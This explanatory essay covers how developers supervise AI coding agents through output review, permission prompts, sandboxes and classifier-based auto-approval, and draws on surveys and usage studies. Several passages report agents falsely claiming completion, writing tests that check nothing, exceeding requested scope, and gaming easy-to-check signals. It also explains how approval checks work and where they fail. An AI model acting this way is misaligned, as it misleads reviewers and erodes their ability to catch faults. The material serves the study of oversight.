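# Supervising AI agents by delegating, reviewing and correcting their work, and how far this scales

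## The basic loop of delegating, reviewing and correcting

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or a file editor. A chatbot answers with text that the person then has to act on, while an agent can edit files itself, run a program to see whether the change worked, and try again if it did not.

People who use agents mostly supervise them in a review loop. They delegate a task, review the result and ask for corrections until they accept the work or drop it. One pass through the loop, from instruction to verdict, is a cycle. People already manage other people this way, and the makers of agents draw on the similarity. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* advises users to guide the coding agent Copilot as they would a human contributor, through comments and reviews. But an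 agent can finish in minutes what takes a colleague a day, and one person can start many agents at once.

### One bug fix, from request to merge

In an invented but ordinary case, an online shop delivers orders of 50 euros or more for free, but a customer complains that the checkout page added a delivery fee to an order of exactly 50 euros. The developer who looks after the shop's code opens a coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The developer tells the agent that orders of exactly 50 euros should ship free, and asks it to find out why they don't and fix it.

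Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides an agent's work into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. A request to fix failing tests might turn into six steps: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. A test is a short program that runs a piece of the code and checks the answer. The shop's tests all pass at first, because nobody wrote one for an order of exactly 50 euros. So the agent writes one, runs it, and sees it fail. It finds the cause in the checkout code, where a comparison reads "more than 50" instead of "50 or more". It corrects the comparison and every test passes, without the developer having to name a file or a command.

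Two controls limit what the agent can do while it works, and OpenAI's *Sandbox* distinguishes between them. The sandbox is a technical boundary around the files the agent can change and the connections it can make. The approval policy determines when the agent must ask before crossing that boundary. Here the agent may edit files in the project folder and run routine commands, but it has no network access. Halfway through, it proposes a command that would copy real orders from the shop's live database as data for its new test. The command needs the network, so the agent stops and shows a permission prompt, a message asking the developer to allow or refuse the step. The developer refuses and tells the agent to use made-up orders instead.

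The agent then opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared body of code that people review before merging. On GitHub, a platform where teams keep and discuss code, a pull request gathers the description, the changed lines, the results of automatic checks and the reviewers' comments in one place, as GitHub's *About pull requests* explains. The changed lines are correct, but the developer reading them remembers that the invoice-printing program has its own copy of the delivery rule, which the agent hasn't changed. If the pull request were merged, a customer would see free delivery at checkout and a delivery fee on the invoice. The tests missed this because none of them compares the two.

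The developer comments on the pull request that the invoice code repeats this rule, and asks the agent to put the rule in one place, use it in both, and add a test that they agree. Real requests can be shorter, and the examples in GitHub's *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request* (2026) include "Fix the failing tests" and a request to add a test for a missing input. The agent revises the code, runs the tests and adds the new version to the same pull request. The developer reads the new version, finds nothing wrong and merges the pull request.

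In some teams a second person would have to read the agent's work too. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, when a project requires approvals, the approval of the person who gave Copilot the task does not count, which in effect treats that person as an author.

### Finished work and single actions

The developer in this example did two kinds of checking. Reading the pull request was output review, which means judging the finished work. Answering the permission prompt was action approval, which means allowing or refusing a single step before the agent takes it.

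Output review and action approval catch different faults. Someone approving the agent's steps one by one would not have found the invoice mistake, since opening a file, changing a comparison and running tests are all harmless. Copying the customer data may not have left a trace in the changed lines, so a reviewer reading the pull request would have missed it. The two checks also differ in what a person can still repair afterwards. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a developer can undo file edits. Anthropic warns that this does not work for actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments. For those actions, a check beforehand is much more useful than one afterwards.

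The two can overlap. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a setting in which the agent first writes a plan and makes no edits until the person approves it. The plan is a small piece of finished work, but approving it also sets how far the agent may go without asking. Similarly, GitHub by default does not start automatic checks when Copilot adds code to a pull request. Those checks can have access to passwords and keys, so GitHub tells reviewers to inspect the change before letting the checks run.

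Either the user or a second model can review an agent's actions before they run. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent asks the user before most file edits, commands and uses of the network. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place and blocks the ones it rates as risky. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on its individual and team subscriptions start in auto mode from August 14, 2026, and recent versions of the program start that way in the terminal on every plan. Many Claude Code users therefore now have to switch on manual approval, which Anthropic still recommends for high-stakes changes to live systems. OpenAI still sends Codex's prompts to the user by default and offers a reviewing agent as an option.

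### In the loop and on the loop

The developer could also have responded to the invoice mistake by changing the process that produced it. Morris (2026), of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, distinguishes people "in the loop" from people "on the loop" in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*. People in the loop check each result, at the extreme every line of code, while people on the loop design and adjust the process that produces and checks the results. Morris calls that process the harness, meaning the specifications, quality checks and workflow guidance that steer the agents. (Anthropic uses the word more narrowly, for the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it sees.) People outside the loop say what they want and leave agents to do all the work of making it.

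When an agent's work is bad, someone in the loop fixes it, by editing it or by telling the agent what to correct, while someone on the loop changes the harness so that the next result comes out right. The developer in the example was in the loop. A developer on the loop would have added a line to the project's instruction file, which the agent loads at the start of every session, stating that delivery rules belong in one place. They would also have added an automatic check that fails whenever another file contains its own delivery threshold. This might take an hour, compared with two minutes for the comment, but it is worth doing if the same kind of mistake would otherwise keep coming back. Once in place, the instruction and the check take almost no more of the developer's time, even after a thousand changes.

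Morris argues for working on the loop because people who inspect everything become a bottleneck, and because agents write better code when they can measure its quality themselves. Programmers made a similar change when they began writing tests as they worked instead of leaving all the testing to a separate team at the end.

A harness's weakness is that it contains only the checks somebody has thought of. The developer knew about the invoice code from working on it, and the mistake prompted the new check. A person on the loop therefore needs a way to learn about failures the checks miss. Morris would feed the harness data from the running system, have agents recommend improvements to it, and eventually have some of those recommendations applied without human approval. Morris concedes that this might then look a lot like having people out of the loop, at least for standard work that teams do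 often.

### What to delegate, what to review and what to own

OpenAI's *Building an AI-Native Engineering Team* sets out one version of this workflow for engineering managers. It divides software development into seven phases. In each phase, some work goes to agents, some needs human review, and some stays with people. The table summarizes the scheme.

| Phase | Delegate | Review | Own |
|---|---|---|---|
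| Plan | First look at feasibility and dependencies | Accuracy, completeness, estimates of effort | Priorities, direction, trade-offs |
| Design | Project scaffolding, turning mock-ups into components | Design conventions, quality, accessibility | Architecture, overall design, user experience |
| Build | First version of well-specified features | Design choices, performance, security | New abstractions, ambiguous requirements |
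| Test | First draft of test cases and tests | Shortcuts and placeholder tests | Whether the tests match what users need |
| Review | First reading of a code change | Architecture, conventions, fit with requirements | Final review, merging, the code in live use |
| Document | Summaries, lists of dependencies | Documents on core services and public interfaces | Standards, and anything with legal or safety weight |
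| Deploy and maintain | Reading logs, finding suspect changes, proposing fixes | Diagnoses and repair steps | New kinds of incident, sensitive changes, final sign-off |

In the delivery example, the agent did the searching, editing and first test. The developer reviewed the pull request and was responsible for the decision to merge and for the rule that a 50-euro order gets free delivery.

The row on tests is more important than it looks. Tests take the least effort of any check in the loop, but an agent that writes both the code and the tests can pass by writing tests that check nothing. OpenAI therefore wants engineers to read model-written tests thoroughly. It also suggests having the agent write the tests and the code in separate sessions, and confirming that a new test fails before the agent starts on the feature.

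OpenAI sells a coding agent and its guide is a recommendation, so it is not much evidence of what teams do. Every row has an entry under "Review", so each task a team delegates adds to what its people have to read. OpenAI reduces this reading somewhat by having an agent review first and pointing engineers towards architecture and requirements. But engineers still do the final review, which involves reading a change and understanding its implications, and OpenAI gives no advice on what to do when they don't have enough time for it.

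### More output, the same hours of reading

Developers will probably run out of time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* observes that writing the code or running the experiment now takes almost no human time, though it still uses computing power. A team that wants more output can pay for more computing power and run more agents, but it cannot give its developers more hours in the day.

Some made-up numbers show how quickly the two come apart. Suppose a change like the delivery fix takes ten minutes to read properly, and a developer can read attentively for three hours a day. That makes 18 changes. One agent that finishes a change every half hour produces 16 in an eight-hour day, which just about fits. Ten such agents produce 160, or nearly 27 hours of reading per day, and that is before anyone reads a second version. Quicker agents make matters worse unless their work also becomes quicker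 to check. (Reading is not the only limit on fan-out, the number of machines or agents that one person can keep working at the same time.)

Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as quickly as its model Claude writes it. A bottleneck is arguably the mild outcome, since finished work only has to wait. Reviewers will be tempted to clear the backlog by skimming, reading only some of the changes, or having another model read them.

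Researchers had a name for this kind of problem well before coding agents were in common use. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) called it "scalable oversight" and gave the example of a robot that cleans an office. The best measure of its work would be how happy the user is after inspecting the result in detail for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so the training has to rely on signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can satisfy that signal by hiding the mess. The researchers proposed stretching a "limited oversight budget" by combining a few thorough judgements with frequent use of an imperfect substitute. They saw the same difficulty in action approval, because a robot may take too many risky actions, or take them too fast, for a person to judge each one.

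In the bug fix, the developer's careful reading is the time-consuming judgement, and the passing tests correspond to the absence of visible dirt. The first version of the fix passed its tests but was wrong. Amodei and colleagues were concerned with training, where the judgement shapes the model, whereas a verdict in the review loop decides what happens to one piece of work. Still, an agent that keeps editing until the tests pass is also relying on the easy-to-check signal.

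Later work moved the emphasis from cost to difficulty. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people "on most skills relevant to the task". A reviewer of such systems might be unable to tell good work from bad even with unlimited time. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) note that much of the existing research deals with outputs that are too difficult for any human to judge. They instead study outputs that people could judge but that arrive too fast and in too great a number. Other recent definitions, such as the one in *LLM Wardens* (2026), include both volume and complexity, so that scalable oversight means supervising AI whose work is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check unaided.

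The review loop is an everyday instance of this problem, and the difficulty is mostly the volume of work. Any competent developer could check the delivery fix, but not 160 such fixes a day. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI work threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand.

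The volume of work that agents produce can also affect how difficult it is to check. The developer caught the invoice mistake because they knew the rest of the code. If agents write most of a program and people only skim it, people lose that knowledge, and changes that were easy to check become hard. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension meaningless. For work that is too difficult to judge, researchers have developed proposals such as debate, in which two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. But Bodkin and colleagues know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output. Ye and Benton come close to addressing this problem, but their methods are for training a model, so a developer with 160 pull requests to read cannot use them directly.

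## How developers supervise coding agents at work

Since mid-2025, researchers have observed developers supervising agents on real tasks, interviewed and surveyed developers, and counted approvals and interruptions in usage records. They agree that much of the developers' effort goes into planning the work and reviewing it afterwards, but they agree less on how closely developers watch an agent while it works.

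### From Sheridan's five steps to seven stages

Pilots and power plant operators were supervising automatic machines decades before coding agents existed, a practice engineers call supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, describe it as a cycle in which the supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes where necessary, and learns from the experience to plan better. The supervisor makes small adjustments while monitoring, with little or no delay. It takes longer for an intervention to lead to new instructions, and longer still for what the supervisor has learned to inform the next plan.

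The supervisor first decided what should happen and then programmed the computer by translating that decision into commands it could execute. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, calls this programming step teaching and describes the machines as "closely-watched and frequently reprogrammed robots".

*The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) examined how well this model fits coding agents. The researchers, most of them at KAIST in South Korea, watched 19 developers with 3 to 26 years of experience work for about 40 minutes each. The developers used their own agents on their own projects, for example to fix order bugs in a trading system or move a blog to a new database, and said aloud what they were thinking. Afterwards, each drew a diagram of how they supervise. The researchers derived seven stages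 from the diagrams and observations.

| Stage | What the developer does | What comes next | Sheridan's step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets goals, limits and success criteria, often over several drafts | Monitor or wait | Plan, plus the first teaching |
| Monitor | Watches the agent's reasoning, commands and file changes | Wait or review; back to plan if the work has gone badly wrong | Monitor |
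| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else | Monitor or review | None |
| Review | Checks the finished work, usually in several ways | Teach, manual fix or acceptance | Part of monitor |
| Teach | Tells the agent what to correct | Monitor or wait, then review | Intervene, then teach again |
| Manual fix | Makes the correction by hand | Review | Part of intervene |
| Update assets (optional) | Records lessons in files that guide later work | The next plan | Learn |

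Developers now do the first round of teaching when they plan, because an agent can act on a plan written in ordinary language. One participant writes down the situation, what the agent should implement and what it should watch out for, then uses this text as the agent's instructions. Another discusses the plan with an AI until satisfied, and only then assigns the work.

Sheridan's model has no waiting stage, but the participants insisted that waiting was different from monitoring. One planned the next task while waiting, and another watched YouTube. A third read the agent's output for a while, did something else, came back, and stopped the agent only if something seemed seriously wrong.

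They also treated review as a separate stage, while Sheridan includes judging results in monitoring. One participant explained that a plan never captures everything the developer wants. The agent guesses the rest, and the developer can see those guesses only in the result. Sheridan's older model probably had less need for a separate review stage because power plant operators have no finished product to read through, so watching the process was much the same as judging the result.

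Sheridan described a supervisor who could intervene by giving new instructions or by taking over. Developers still do both, but mostly after the agent has finished. Sheridan and Hennessy expected operators to take over when they lost trust in the automation, and noted that beyond some point an operator would be more efficient without it. A participant who changed some code by hand said it was quicker than asking the agent.

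The last difference is that the developers not only learn, as the supervisor does in Sheridan's model, but also write what they have learned into instruction files and project documents. Morris calls this "working on the loop".

Park and colleagues showed the participants Sheridan's model before asking for the diagrams, which may partly explain why the two models resemble each other. Forty minutes is also short, and people who know they are being watched may check more than usual. The seven stages describe what developers do, but the study offers no evidence on which way of supervising produces better code.

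### What developers write about supervising

Park and colleagues then used the seven stages to analyse 102 Reddit threads, with 12,912 comments, from mid-May to mid-August 2026. They marked 1,114 passages about supervision in a random 30 of these threads. About a third (366) were about review, 230 about updating assets and 204 about planning, but only 73 were about monitoring and 40 about fixing things by hand. The counts reflect what people choose to write about, which may differ from how they spend their time. The sample also favours enthusiasts, because the researchers picked the threads in which a model had found the most passages about supervision, and 96 of the 102 came from forums devoted to Claude Code or Codex.

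Many posters complained about agents that drift from the task. An agent may change the success criteria while it works, add features nobody asked for, or, over a long session, build each fix on its own earlier assumptions. Posters also complained about code that worked but was repetitive or full of needless precautions, and they worried about losing track of programs they no longer wrote themselves. One poster regularly rewrites a risky function without the agent, "just to keep the map in my head".

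To prevent drift, posters put a lot of work into the plan. One writes a "change contract" that lists the files the agent may edit, the expected behaviour and what must stay the same. Another writes one line saying that the work is done when a particular test passes and nothing outside a particular file has changed. These limits make the result much easier to review, but how well they work depends on what the developer knows when writing them. In the delivery example, a contract confining the agent to the checkout file would have ruled out the correct fix, because the invoice program also needed changing.

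Posters also automate the corrections they are tired of repeating. One distinguishes written instructions from hooks, which are small programs that run automatically at set points in an agent's work. An agent may give an instruction less weight as a session fills up with other material, but a hook runs every time. One poster's hook runs the most relevant test right after each edit, so that any breakage shows up before the agent makes more edits.

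Some posters say that with a good enough plan, agents can run for days and still deliver clean code. These reports are unverified, and records of ordinary use suggest that few developers plan this way. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites Tang and colleagues' analysis of 11,579 code-editor sessions, in which developers rarely specified tasks up front and instead refined their requests as they went. People do seem to read a plan when an agent presents one. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts.

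### Four forms of oversight and four shortcuts

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Of the 17, 13 had programmed for at least seven years and 12 used agents every day.

The researchers distinguish four forms of oversight, mainly by when they happen:

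- *A priori control* comes before any task and consists of settings and standing instructions, such as a list of things the agent may never delete.
- *Co-planning* means working out the approach with the agent and splitting the task into small pieces. One interviewee had learned to do this after leaving an agent alone and finding that it made an important technical decision in one part of the project and a conflicting one hours later.
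- *Real-time monitoring* means watching the agent as it works and stepping in.
- *Post hoc review* means checking the finished work and getting it corrected.

The interviewees did little real-time monitoring. Most never deliberately looked at the agent's reasoning, and they noticed trouble from indirect signs such as an unusually long run. One developer found that redirecting an agent that had gone off course didn't work, and would instead stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that monitoring was rare because the interviewees delegated small tasks, which agents finished quickly. Developers who give agents longer tasks today may have more reason to monitor them.

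How thoroughly the interviewees reviewed an agent's code depended on what it was for. One approved every line, because colleagues relied on them in meetings to know exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. For work between these extremes, the interviewees used four shortcuts.

Some developers review the agent's plan instead of its work. One said that they look at the plan, object if they dislike something, and don't care what the agent does in between. This fails when the agent departs from the plan. In the delivery example, the developer might approve a plan under which checkout and invoices will share one rule. If the agent then discovered that the invoice program cannot load the checkout code, it might copy the rule across and report that the two now agree. The report would be correct, but the two would disagree once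 somebody changed the threshold in only one place. Real agents sometimes depart from much simpler instructions. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, includes one in which a user asked for an edit to a README file, a project's introductory document, and the agent started running installation commands. The user, who was watching, interrupted and repeated the request word for word.

Developers often took passing tests to mean that the code was correct. Reading test results takes much less time than reading code, and developers can use a failed test to work out where to look. But the first version of the delivery fix passed all its tests and was wrong, and tests also miss side effects that nobody thought to check. For example, if an agent began saving customers' card numbers to a log file to help it find a bug, every order would still be processed correctly. In one *SWE-chat* case,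 the agent reported a successful fix, and the user had to send a screenshot to show that the feature was still broken. One interviewee thought that people could ignore the code entirely if they took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured everything the product should do. Somebody would then have to review the tests instead and notice anything they left out.

Skimming was a third way to save time. One interviewee reads the agent's summary and looks over the method signatures, the lines that give the name and inputs of each piece of code. This check would miss the original delivery bug, because "more than 50" and "50 or more" differ by only one character in most programming languages and the signature is the same for both. An agent that hadn't noticed its mistake would probably summarize its work as "free delivery from 50 euros".

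Finally, interviewees tended to trust agents in areas they didn't know well, which Dhanorkar and colleagues see as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automatic system's proposals without enough checking. One developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit". Go functions usually report failure by returning an error value, which the calling code can ignore. A newcomer reviewing an online shop's code might not notice that nothing checks whether an order was saved, and the shop would then confirm orders it had lost. Another interviewee gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the answer more if they agreed. This helps when the agents make different mistakes, but two models that learned from the same outdated manual may well give the same wrong answer.

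The researchers at first disagreed about whether these habits were risky shortcuts or ways of coping, but settled on calling them necessary adaptations because nobody can follow everything an agent does. This seems fair, but the shortcuts are less independent of each other than they look. The agent often helps write the plan and the tests, and it also writes the summary. An agent with no information about the invoice program will leave it out of all three, and a developer who checks them will find that they match despite the omission.

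### Why a correction can reopen the whole review

Another problem, according to two of the interviewees, is that developers who ask an agent to fix one thing have to review everything again, because the agent may have changed other things too, sometimes for no good reason. About half of the developers in a later survey had stepped in because an agent changed more than they had asked for.

Reading only the differences between the two versions, which standard tools can display, works when the correction is small and self-contained. In other cases a developer can miss errors this way, because unchanged code can behave differently if it relies on code that has changed. Suppose the agent in the delivery example moves the fee calculation into a shared function, as the developer requested, and makes the function return the fee in cents because the invoice program works in cents. The agent adjusts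 the checkout page to match, but not the program that sends confirmation emails, which also uses the function and still expects euros. Customers now read that delivery costs 490 euros instead of 4.90. The email program does not appear among the changed lines, and a developer who had checked it the day before would have found nothing wrong with it.

After an agent revises its code, the developer has to reread the new lines and work out which of their earlier conclusions still hold. In the worst case none do, and the second review takes as long as the first, which reduces how many agents one person can supervise. Splitting the work into small, separately testable pieces limits how much a correction can affect. This extra reviewing may also explain why developers make some fixes by hand, since they then at least know which lines they have changed.

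*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* reports that only 44% of the code agents wrote in 6,000 sessions from the *SWE-chat* research survived into the final saved versions. Some of the rest was presumably faulty, and some may have been a first attempt that the agent or the developer later improved.

### What 203 developers find demanding

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, a year after the Microsoft interviews. Half used agents every day, and 79% used Claude Code. The table gives the most common answers to four questions. The last row covers 175 written answers, which could fall into more than one category.

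| Question | Most common answers |
|---|---|
| What is very or extremely demanding? | Making sense of code that they did not write (59%); keeping track of what has changed in different files, sessions or agents (58%); not knowing whether the output is right and complete (57%) |
| Which faults occur often? | Claiming completion with parts missing or broken (41%); over-engineering (41%); plausible but incorrect output (39%) |
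| Why do you step in? | The agent misunderstood the task or headed the wrong way (65%); chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%); changed more than requested (51%) |
| What would make you grant more autonomy? | Reliable work (66%); seeing what the agent does and why (35%); firm limits on what it can do (34%); being able to undo or contain mistakes (19%) |

The faults help explain the demands. When an agent wrongly reports that it has finished, the developer must look for what is missing, and a list of changed lines is little help with that. Over-engineering gives the developer more code to read. Plausible but incorrect output is easy to miss when skimming, and 51% of respondents found it hard to spot problems in code that looked right.

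Most respondents (83%) said that agents reduced their workload, and half of all respondents said this but also rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. Half admitted that they sometimes approve code they do not fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long.

Developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues gave agents only slightly more freedom on harmless work than on risky work. The survey covered 11 activities, such as testing, planning and security work. Differences between activities explained about 2% of the variation in how much autonomy respondents gave their agents, while differences between developers explained about 28%. The rest includes individual preferences for particular activities, and measurement error. How freely an agent may work on security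 therefore seems to depend more on who is using it than on the type of work. Wu and colleagues recommend that teams agree on permissions instead of leaving them to each person's habits.

Respondents who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Respondents who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve without looking closely than those who did not (70% against 43%). That gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. However, approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance can be sensible, and the researchers did not ask whether respondents had already exempted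 such commands from approval.

Reliability was the most common condition for giving agents more freedom, but in 59% of the written answers, developers asked for some way to see, limit or undo what the agent does. One respondent would allow broad freedom if the agent could not easily create "a large, silent failure". An agent that rarely fails does not quite meet that condition, because the developer might still not notice a failure.

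All these figures are self-reports from people who chose to take part for a small payment. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and discarded 380, many because the respondents finished suspiciously fast and a few because they identified themselves as bots. Respondents came from 25 countries, but nearly two thirds lived in the United States. The main results were in the same direction for people recruited through social media and referrals as for those from a paid research panel, which is somewhat reassuring.

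### Approving more and interrupting more

Usage records don't rely on developers' own accounts of how they work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users by how many sessions they have had. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work from when the agent starts until it stops.

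Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In Anthropic's view, good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and the company advises against rules that would require people to approve every action. Anthropic sells the agent, so it has an interest in people letting the agent run. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a more sceptical news report on the same data, observes that experienced users grant more freedom but do not intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the data, since experienced users interrupt nearly twice as often as new users but still let more than 90% of turns run without interruption.

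The comparison between new and experienced users has several limitations. Anthropic points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that Claude Code's settings at the time pushed new users towards manual approval. The approval and interruption figures also include only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Some of the difference may therefore come from comparing heavy users with everyone else, rather than from people changing as they learn. The share of automatic approval is also out of date, because many users have started in auto mode by default since August 2026.

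Users may interrupt agents more often without catching more mistakes. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14%, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Anthropic does not list stopping a dangerous command among the common reasons. This fits the survey, where 65% of respondents had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, and only 34% because of a risky or destructive command.

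A second study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examines what people still decide in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it counts as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. That matches the emphasis on planning in the interviews and on Reddit.

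The study also compares users by how well they seem to know the subject of the task, rather than by how long they have used the tool. In sessions with apparent experts, each prompt led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for novices. Some of this gap comes from differences in the work. With the type and value of the task, the user's occupation and several other factors held constant, each of the four steps from novice to expert added about 9% more actions, or roughly 40% in total. Novices reached what Anthropic calls verified success in 15% of sessions, and users at the intermediate level or above did so in 28% to 33%. The users whose prompts led to more actions therefore also tended to get better results, which suggests that letting an agent do more per prompt is not just carelessness.

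The measurements are rough, though. Claude rated both expertise and success from the transcripts, and one sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user. A session that went well for other reasons could make its user look more expert. Verified success required hard evidence such as passing tests, saved code or the user's explicit approval, so a session in which the developer trusted passing tests and accepted faulty code would have counted as a success. Anthropic could not see whether anyone later used the code.

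Whether experienced users supervise less or just differently depends on the kind of fault. Interrupting is a reasonable way to deal with a misunderstood task or a bad approach, because the developer can see the agent going wrong and can usually discard its work so far. This only works if somebody is watching, though. In the survey, 57% said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed, but the Microsoft interviewees rarely did, and the waiting stage exists because developers turn to other things.

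The change looks more like a loss for destructive actions, because a developer who interrupts after the agent has deleted a database is too late. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public API are irreversible, but those are the actions that checks beforehand are meant to catch. Wu and colleagues also found no sign that developers who grant more autonomy make up for it elsewhere. These developers used no more safeguards than others and tended to approve prompts with less scrutiny.

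None of these studies measured a catch rate, the share of real faults that a reviewer finds. The number of interventions is a poor substitute, because people may intervene less when they stop paying attention or when there is less to correct. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. In an experiment by Anthropic, people approved most of the dangerous commands that appeared in permission prompts, so experienced users who stop answering prompts may lose less protection than it seems.

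## Approving an agent's actions one at a time

A permission prompt usually covers one action, often a single command. In OpenAI's Codex, users can approve the action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. A prompt can stop a deletion or a data leak only if the user reads it, and agents can show a great many prompts.

### Why prompts multiply

Fixing one bug can take an agent half a dozen steps or more, and each can be a separate command. Without a sandbox, almost any of these commands could in principle do damage. According to Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Codex users on Windows had two options in September 2025, before OpenAI had built a sandbox for them. They could approve nearly every command, even those that only read something, or give the agent full access with no approvals.

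A sandbox removes most approval prompts, because routine commands can run inside it without approval. The remaining prompts are for actions that reach outside the sandbox, and most of these are harmless too. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) write that they are often "mundane network calls or simple python scripts" in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, an account of OpenAI's own system.

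Many prompts also give the user little information about what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and traces 31 of them partly to prompts that showed a command but not its effects. For example, a request to run the script setup.py looks routine, but approving it means approving everything in the script. The prompt in the delivery example was easy to answer because the command named the shop's live database. If the agent had put the same step into a script called make_test_data.py, the developer would have seen only a harmless-looking name.

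In 80 of the 290 reports, the user had let every action run without prompts, because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds per session. Other users write rules that approve whole groups of commands in advance. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written such a rule by June 2026. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python script can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found similar Python rules among a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff.

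### Approving 97% of prompts and rejecting 39% of plans

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts, which means they approve 97%. Five months earlier, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93%. Anthropic attributes the high rate to approval fatigue, in which people who have to approve action after action stop paying attention to what they approve.

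Developers' accounts partly support this. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that 61% of careful code reviewers often approve some actions without looking closely.

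But 76.6% of the respondents to Salerno and colleagues' survey said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Sorting prompts this way is a sensible response to a large number of them, but it works only if people can tell at a glance which ones need careful reading. They can't tell that from a request to run a script with an unremarkable name.

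Users reject 39% of plans. An agent typically presents a plan once per task, in ordinary language, and the developer decides whether it describes what they want. A command prompt, by contrast, interrupts other work and requires a technical judgement about one line of text. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares what users see in each case and finds that plans and previews of changed lines carry the most information. Raw commands carry the least, and they make up most of the approval prompts in current products. People may therefore answer more carefully when a question is rare, readable and about their own aims.

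Some of the gap arises simply because rejecting a plan is a normal part of working on it, while refusing a command usually means that something is wrong. Anthropic explains that the option for rejecting a plan in Claude Code reads "No, keep planning", and the user then tells the agent what to change. Many of the 39% are therefore presumably drafts sent back for improvement.

A 97% approval rate also doesn't prove that people are careless. Suppose that 5 of every 1,000 prompts are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would refuse those 5 and approve 99.5%. Someone who refused 30 at random would approve 97% and, on average, let through 97% of the dangerous ones. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it receives, more than Claude Code's users do. Researchers can measure how well people check only if they know which prompts are dangerous, and the easiest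 way to know is to plant them.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic did this to compare people with the classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode. Most actions never reach the classifier, because Anthropic lets the agent read and search files, and edit those inside the project, without review. These actions either change nothing or are easy to inspect and undo. The classifier reviews most of the rest, including shell commands and requests to websites.

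The model checks an action in two stages. In the first, it quickly answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is to block, the model reviews the action again and reasons about it before deciding. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%.

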